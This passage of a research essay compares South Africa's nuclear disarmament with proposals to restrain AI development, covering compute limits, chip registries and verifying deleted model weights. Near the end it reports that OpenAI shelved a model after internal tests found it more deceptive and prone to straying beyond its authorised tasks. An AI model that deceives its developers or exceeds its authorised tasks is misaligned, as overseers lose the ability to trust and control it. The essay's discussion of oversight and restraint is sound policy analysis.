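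The government's handling of its HEU fits Stumpf's worry about the awkwardness of handing over finished weapons better than a fear of what the ANC might do with the material. If keeping bomb material from the ANC had been the main aim, the government could have sold the HEU abroad, and *Foreign Affairs* mentions reports that the AEC was trying to. In July 1993, however, Stumpf assured the ANC that the AEC would not sell during the transition. The AEC estimated that a sale would bring in R15 million, while using the HEU to make medical isotopes would earn R400 million to R500 million over ten years. The next government therefore inherited the uranium.

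### From Botha to de Klerk

Liberman tested whether organisations inside the state could explain the programme and its end. He found some support for this, since secrecy gave the nuclear establishment unusual influence, but politicians made the decisive choices to arm and to disarm. He also found partial support for explanations based on security and on economic pressure. He concluded that he could not use the case to decide between them because they led to much the same predictions. Purkitt and Burgess criticised him for leaving out political psychology.

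The person at the top does seem to have mattered. Under P. W. Botha, the military and intelligence services had pushed the Department of Foreign Affairs aside. A memo of September 1988 from the department shows what it thought of the bomb. It could see only three possible reasons to continue, and rejected each:

- **Use.** The department asked "against whom" South Africa could use such a weapon in so sparsely populated a region. Fallout would harm the whole subcontinent, and the world's response would destroy the government that had used it.
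- **Deterrence.** ANC attacks, boycotts and sanctions had all continued. Revealing the weapons might even provoke the superpowers into striking first.
- **National pride.** The country would gain more respect as a leading member of the nuclear community than by admitting that it needed such weapons to survive.

Armscor and the AEC disagreed, and Armscor wanted to make the weapons ready for tactical use. The department lost the argument while Botha was in charge. He had a stroke in January 1989, gave up the party leadership in February and resigned as president in August. De Klerk took the department's side within weeks of succeeding him. Opposition had weakened by then because Armscor saw a better future in satellites and conventional weapons. De Klerk recalls that nobody argued forcefully against him.

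He has also said that he had moral misgivings about the programme from the time he first learned of it, as a minister. That may be true, but his misgivings made no difference until he was president. He sat on the cabinet committee that oversaw the programme, and *Foreign Affairs* reports that all decisions about it were unanimous.

### What the earlier dates show

Most of the events before 1989 that look like early steps towards disarmament are weaker evidence of it than they first appear. The 1985 cap of seven devices came with R36 million for new and upgraded facilities, and by the end of the decade the annual weapons budget had at least doubled, to between R20 million and R25 million. The government also responded to sanctions, which were already painful, by keeping the bomb.

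In September 1987 P. W. Botha announced that he was willing to negotiate about joining the NPT. The IAEA's board had just voted 22 to 12 to suspend South Africa, and the announcement delayed a final decision. Pauly calls the announcement a ploy. A cabinet committee had earlier told officials to drag out talks with the agency as long as they could, and around this time Armscor was back at the Kalahari test site.

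South Africa asked the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union for NPT talks in July 1988. Van Wyk and Möser link this request to fears that the war in Angola would escalate, so interest in the treaty grew while the threat was still high. The request also came before anyone expected de Klerk to hand over power. Neither the New York accords nor fear of an ANC government can therefore explain why South Africa first considered the NPT, but its isolation can. Talking about the treaty required little of South Africa, however, and Armscor went on finishing bombs until November 1989.

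Production continued for nearly a year after the accords, which suggests that peace in Angola was not enough to end the programme. Part of the reason may be that Botha's illness left nobody able to reverse the policy, and van Wyk and Möser stress how uncertain those months were. Even so, the programme did not stop until a new president acted.

Van Wyk and Möser call the decision a "confluence" of domestic and international causes. That is probably right, but the causes played different roles. The accords made disarmament safe, isolation gave South Africa a reason to join the NPT, and de Klerk was willing to accept the political damage of joining, which Botha was not. The coming transfer of power made the decision more urgent. Möser's book appears to give more weight to the end of the Cold War and the fading threat. In *Disarmament dividend*, Möser (2025) stresses both domestic conditions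 and a favourable international setting, and warns that promises of sanctions relief do little to influence a state under sanctions for several things at once.

The book's newer findings mostly concern why South Africa waited until July 1991 to join the treaty. The government feared a backlash from white conservatives and wanted neighbouring states to sign first, so that it could present joining as a political win. The United States and the Soviet Union together pressed those neighbours to sign. This foreign pressure was effective, but it came after de Klerk had decided to dismantle the devices.

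### In what sense it was voluntary

De Klerk says South Africa disarmed "voluntarily". No treaty required it to disarm, and no army was about to force it. Foreign governments suspected the devices existed but could not prove it. Ukraine, by contrast, gave up its inherited Soviet weapons under heavy pressure from Washington and Moscow.

De Klerk also believed he had a choice. At a cabinet retreat in December 1989, after ministers heard how badly sanctions were hurting the economy, he said the country could "hold out for another ten or fifteen years", but he preferred to negotiate before it was forced to yield. He was talking about the whole political settlement, and had already approved the dismantling, but the same reasoning probably applied to the bomb. South Africa could have survived holding out, though sanctions had made that expensive.

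The expected change of government also made the sacrifice smaller than it looks, because de Klerk and his colleagues would probably have lost control of the weapons within a few years anyway. P. W. Botha also faced growing sanctions in 1985, but he had no intention of giving up white rule, and he kept the bomb.

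## What the case can show about holding back AI, 2000 to 2026

Writers on AI have argued from nuclear history since at least 2000. Four of the writers who deal most directly with restraint give South Africa a footnote, a few passing mentions or nothing, though it is an obvious case to raise when asking whether anyone gives up a powerful capability they already have.

### What writers on AI have taken from nuclear history

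In 2000 Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, published an essay in *Wired* about genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics. He called for "relinquishment", which meant not developing the most dangerous technologies and limiting the search for the knowledge behind them. His model was the United States' decision to abandon biological weapons without preconditions. Joy argued that these weapons took enormous effort to create but could then be copied easily, and that the same was true of the new technologies because ideas, unlike uranium, need no mining or refining. The inventor Ray Kurzweil replied in *Promise and Peril* (2000) that these developments were inevitable and recommended ethical guidelines and oversight instead.

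Matthijs Maas, who writes on law and technology, has since looked for historical evidence against that kind of inevitability. His list of technologies that people delayed or abandoned includes radiological weapons, nuclear-powered aircraft, and most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states considered or undertook. He suspects that people undercount such cases because technologies that nobody built get little mention.

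In Maas's account, unilateral restraint came more easily when a technology took a long time to build and earned nothing along the way, when a single institution controlled it, or when the public disliked it. He finds these conditions weak or missing in AI, and he doesn't claim that restraint on AI would be easy, or even wise. South Africa's programme had at least two of these features, since the state owned all of it and the bombs earned no money.

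Carl Robichaud, who co-leads the nuclear weapons programme at the funder Longview Philanthropy, made a more hopeful case in the magazine Asterisk in 2023. President Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 states might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only nine have them today. Robichaud argues that this is mainly because most governments weighed the advantages and disadvantages and decided against building them. He concludes that "the possible is not inevitable." He mentions South Africa only in passing and dates the dismantling of its weapons to 1989, the year of de Klerk's decision.

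The one specific lesson from South Africa comes from a footnote in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023). Baker writes that the cooperative dismantling helped the IAEA learn what it could do, and what it would need in order to verify that a state had no undeclared facilities. Baker adds that the discovery of Iraq's secret programme did much more to bring about stricter inspections.

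None of the four papers examines why South Africa disarmed or whether an AI developer might do the same. A closer comparison has to start with the history of South Africa's disarmament.

### Stopping before the bomb and after it

Baker counts ten states that have acquired nuclear weapons. If Maas's total includes all ten, the two counts give a rough base rate. The last row adds Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine, which inherited Soviet weapons and returned them to Russia (Mail & Guardian, *South Africa can be proud it got rid of its nukes*, 2022).

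| Group | Total | Stopped or gave up | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Programmes considered or undertaken, low count | 31 | 21 | 68% |
| Programmes considered or undertaken, high count | 38 | 28 | 74% |
| States that built their own weapons | 10 | 1 | 10% |
| States that built or inherited weapons | 13 | 4 | 31% |

About seven in ten programmes ended without a bomb, while one of the ten states that built bombs gave them up. These figures are rough. With only ten states, a standard 95% confidence interval for the 10% figure runs from under 1% to about 45%. Maas's total also includes programmes that governments only considered, which are easy to drop, and some of the others ended under duress, as Iraq's did after the 1991 Gulf War.

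The comparison also exaggerates how much possession itself matters. States that finished a bomb were probably the ones that wanted it most, so they would have been less likely to stop at any stage. But possession probably still has some effect. In South Africa, Armscor and the AEC had come to defend the weapons they built.

On this evidence, nuclear history supports holding back before acquiring a capability much better than it supports giving one up afterwards. That fits the main proposal for an AI halt, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which calls for the United States and China to lead a ban on building AI that far exceeds humans at all cognitive tasks. The paper argues that the halt must come before anyone trains a dangerous system, because afterwards governments would have to police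 every use of that system as well as the training of new ones.

However, the LessWrong forum post *Why I think a global AI pause almost certainly won't happen* points out that nuclear treaties came after the world had seen the bomb, whereas a halt to superintelligence would have to come before anyone had seen it. The states that gave up their programmes early had never owned a bomb, but they knew what one had done to Hiroshima. Robichaud likewise traces the taboo on nuclear weapons to harms that were already plain. The 70% figure is therefore a base rate for giving up a demonstrated weapon that the state had not yet built, and superintelligence has not been demonstrated. For abilities that models already have, such as hacking, the closer match is South Africa, which gave up weapons it had already built, and the base rate for doing that is low.

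### South Africa in 1989 and AI in 2026

De Klerk could end the South African programme with one order because every part of it belonged to the state. Nobody can end AI development that way, because several rival companies build the most capable systems. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months.

Carlsmith's *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* distinguishes restraint that one developer can manage alone from restraint that several must undertake together. (Carlsmith works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity.) A developer acting alone can "burn a lead", spending its head start on safety work, or drop out of the race and accept falling behind. South Africa also acted alone, but it had no competitor to stay ahead of or fall behind, because none of its neighbours was about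 to build a bomb.

Governments do have some of de Klerk's power over companies within their borders, and Carlsmith is more optimistic about domestic regulation than about international agreements. *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't*, an essay by Muhammad Amir published by the Australian Institute of International Affairs, describes a recent case. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department made Anthropic withdraw its strongest models, which Anthropic could do only by switching them off for everyone. The company complied, but the order did not eliminate the capability because, as Anthropic noted, rival systems could already reproduce the vulnerability in question.

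South Africa also no longer faced the enemy that had justified its devices, while the AI race continues. Amir thinks this rivalry rules out a pause, because each government would have to slow down without being able to confirm that the other had.

Carlsmith offers a partial reply with invented numbers. Suppose a country puts the risk of human extinction at 50% if it builds superintelligence first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if both go slowly. Getting there first cuts the risk from 60% to 50% if the rival is racing, but raises it from 10% to 50% if the rival is holding back. Unless the country cares a great deal about winning, its best move is to do whatever its rival does, so mutual restraint could be stable once it began. This is more hopeful than a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side gains by racing no matter what the other does. But the argument fails if one side doesn't believe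 in the danger, as Carlsmith accepts. South Africa's choice was simpler because by late 1989 it could safely give up the bomb without waiting for anyone else to disarm.

Des Browne, a former British defence secretary, argues in RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late* (2026) that no state has an interest in a technology that nobody can control. South Africa's Department of Foreign Affairs made a similar argument in 1988, that the bomb was no use to its owner, but did not prevail until a new president took its side. Browne would need to persuade the leaders of several rival powers at roughly the same time.

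Money also matters more in AI. Nobody was buying South Africa's six devices, and the whole programme cost about $200 million over ten years. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned up to $740 billion of capital spending for 2026 alone, according to the company figures in Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree...* (October 2026). At that rate, they spend $200 million in under three hours, or the inflation-adjusted equivalent in about five, though not all of that money goes to AI. Giving up the bomb cost South Africa almost no income, but an AI company that holds back may lose customers and disappoint the investors who paid for its data centres.

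A halt could be designed to limit this loss. Scher and colleagues propose letting people keep using current AI and banning only new training runs above a certain size. That would protect today's products but not the future ones that much of the spending is presumably meant to develop.

### Counting uranium and counting chips

Verification was a strength of the South African case because inspectors could check whether the uranium accounts balanced. A trained AI model consists of its weights, a large set of numbers stored in files. Deleting one copy does not show that the others are gone, and comparing inputs with outputs would not reveal a copy on a hidden drive. Inspectors would struggle to confirm an AI company's claim that it had destroyed a model, whereas the IAEA was able to confirm the return of the highly enriched uranium.

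The usual reply is to count chips instead. Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised, expensive chips from a concentrated supply chain. Scher and colleagues would use this to enforce limits on training, measured in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations a training run uses:

- Above 10²⁴ FLOP, training would be illegal. Some well-known models from 2025 already exceeded this by a factor of four or five.
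- Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, developers would need approval and monitoring.
- Below 10²² FLOP, they would need neither.

One proposed rule would bar anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) propose adding a registry that tracks each chip from the factory through every change of owner. They use the NPT and the IAEA as one of their models.

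This answers much of Amir's objection that a model cannot be inspected like a reactor, at least for large training runs. Baker also concludes that chip-based verification could become about as manageable as nuclear verification was, if researchers first develop secure and affordable ways to check what chips are doing, such as a tamper-evident log of chip activity. South Africa's experience supports keeping such logs, because the IAEA depended on the Y Plant's daily operating records to check its past production. If governments may one day want to check what AI companies trained in the past, the companies need to keep such records now.

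Counting chips is still a less durable control than counting uranium. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of AI ability falls threefold each year. At that pace, an ability that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today would take 10²² after about 4.2 years, and developers could then train it without any monitoring. The amount of HEU needed for a gun-type bomb did not fall like that. Because the computation needed keeps falling, the proposal also restricts research into better algorithms. This restriction seems much harder to enforce, because inspectors would be looking for ideas, though Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills.

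South Africa's case is more encouraging about what can safely remain after disarmament. The country kept its HEU under IAEA seals, and its engineers kept their knowledge, yet no government has rebuilt the bomb. The proposed AI halt would similarly leave chips in place under inspection. The proposal acknowledges that a country that broke the agreement could then resume development quickly, whereas scrapping the chips and the factories that make them might delay it by a decade or more. The danger is also greater than with stored uranium, because existing AI models can help researchers build better ones, while stored HEU doesn't help anyone make more.

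### Does disarming get punished?

Libya and Ukraine are the standard warnings against giving up weapons. In Peace Magazine's *Disarming Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2025), Debalina Ghoshal asks whether a state that disarms will become a "South Africa", more secure and prosperous, or a "Libya". Muammar Gaddafi gave up Libya's weapons programmes in 2003, and NATO-backed rebels overthrew him in 2011. North Korea has cited his fate as a reason to keep its bombs. Ukraine returned its Soviet weapons after receiving security assurances in 1994, and Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and launched a full-scale invasion in 2022. *You need to know about the Baruch Plan*, a 2026 LessWrong post, concludes that great-power guarantees are worthless to a state without nuclear weapons.

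That is too sweeping, since many states without nuclear weapons have lived safely under an ally's protection. Libya also never had a bomb to give up. But South Africa doesn't refute the warning, because it disarmed after the threat had faded and so never tested whether disarming under threat is safe. Ghoshal's own conclusion is that states can follow South Africa if their security allows it. (Her claim that disarming freed resources for economic renewal is weaker, given how little the programme cost.)

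An AI company that held back could lose business to a rival within months. Other companies would be watching, much as North Korea watched what happened to Libya. If the first developer to make a serious sacrifice falls behind and nobody else slows down, the next one will be harder to persuade.

*The Perils of Pausing AI*, a 2026 opinion piece in the Washington Free Beacon, states the objection to restraint: "Unilateral disarmament does not work, especially for a country already under attack." South Africa is a counterexample to the first half of that sentence but fits the second half fairly well. The article also argues that the NPT failed, because five countries had the bomb when it took effect and four more have acquired it since. That count includes only today's nine nuclear states and omits South Africa, which built its bombs outside the treaty and then gave them up to join.

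Baker judges the NPT's record more favorably. No state has acquired nuclear weapons while it was a member, and North Korea announced its withdrawal before it had any. Some of this success reflects selection, because states that wanted the bomb could stay out, as South Africa did until 1991. De Klerk decided to disarm before the country joined. An AI treaty might likewise confirm and verify a decision to hold back without being able to produce one. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, a 2025 review, reports that Boudreaux and colleagues consider an agreement like the NPT unlikely until the major powers share an understanding of what stability in AI would mean.

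### Two decisions in 2026

Two AI developers held something back in the autumn of 2026. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, according to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, September 2026). Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in tests of alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks.

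By shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI gave up a release date and whatever the model would have earned. It did not give up the capability for long, because GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November, as Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *AI #195* (November 2026). Outsiders could see that GPT-6.1 Astra had not gone on sale, but the tests were internal, and shelving a release does not stop a company from using the model itself. The closest South African parallel is probably Armscor's refusal to count the 1978 demonstration device as a qualified design, after which it built better bombs. This caution was valuable, but its purpose was to make the weapons more reliable.

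The Chinese company Moonshot came closer to giving up an ability. When it released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October, it said it had removed material on cyberattacks from the training data to limit misuse. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (The Next Web, October 2026) reports that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%, so Moonshot gave up 9.5 points of a possible 57.5-point gain, or about a sixth, and the new model was still far better at hacking than its predecessor.

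Moonshot no longer controls how long even that sacrifice lasts. The company made the weights public on 4 November, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), so anyone with enough skill and computing power can try to train the missing knowledge back in. But publication makes part of the claim easier to check, because outsiders can run the hacking test on the released model. To confirm what Moonshot removed, they would also need its training data and the higher-scoring version.
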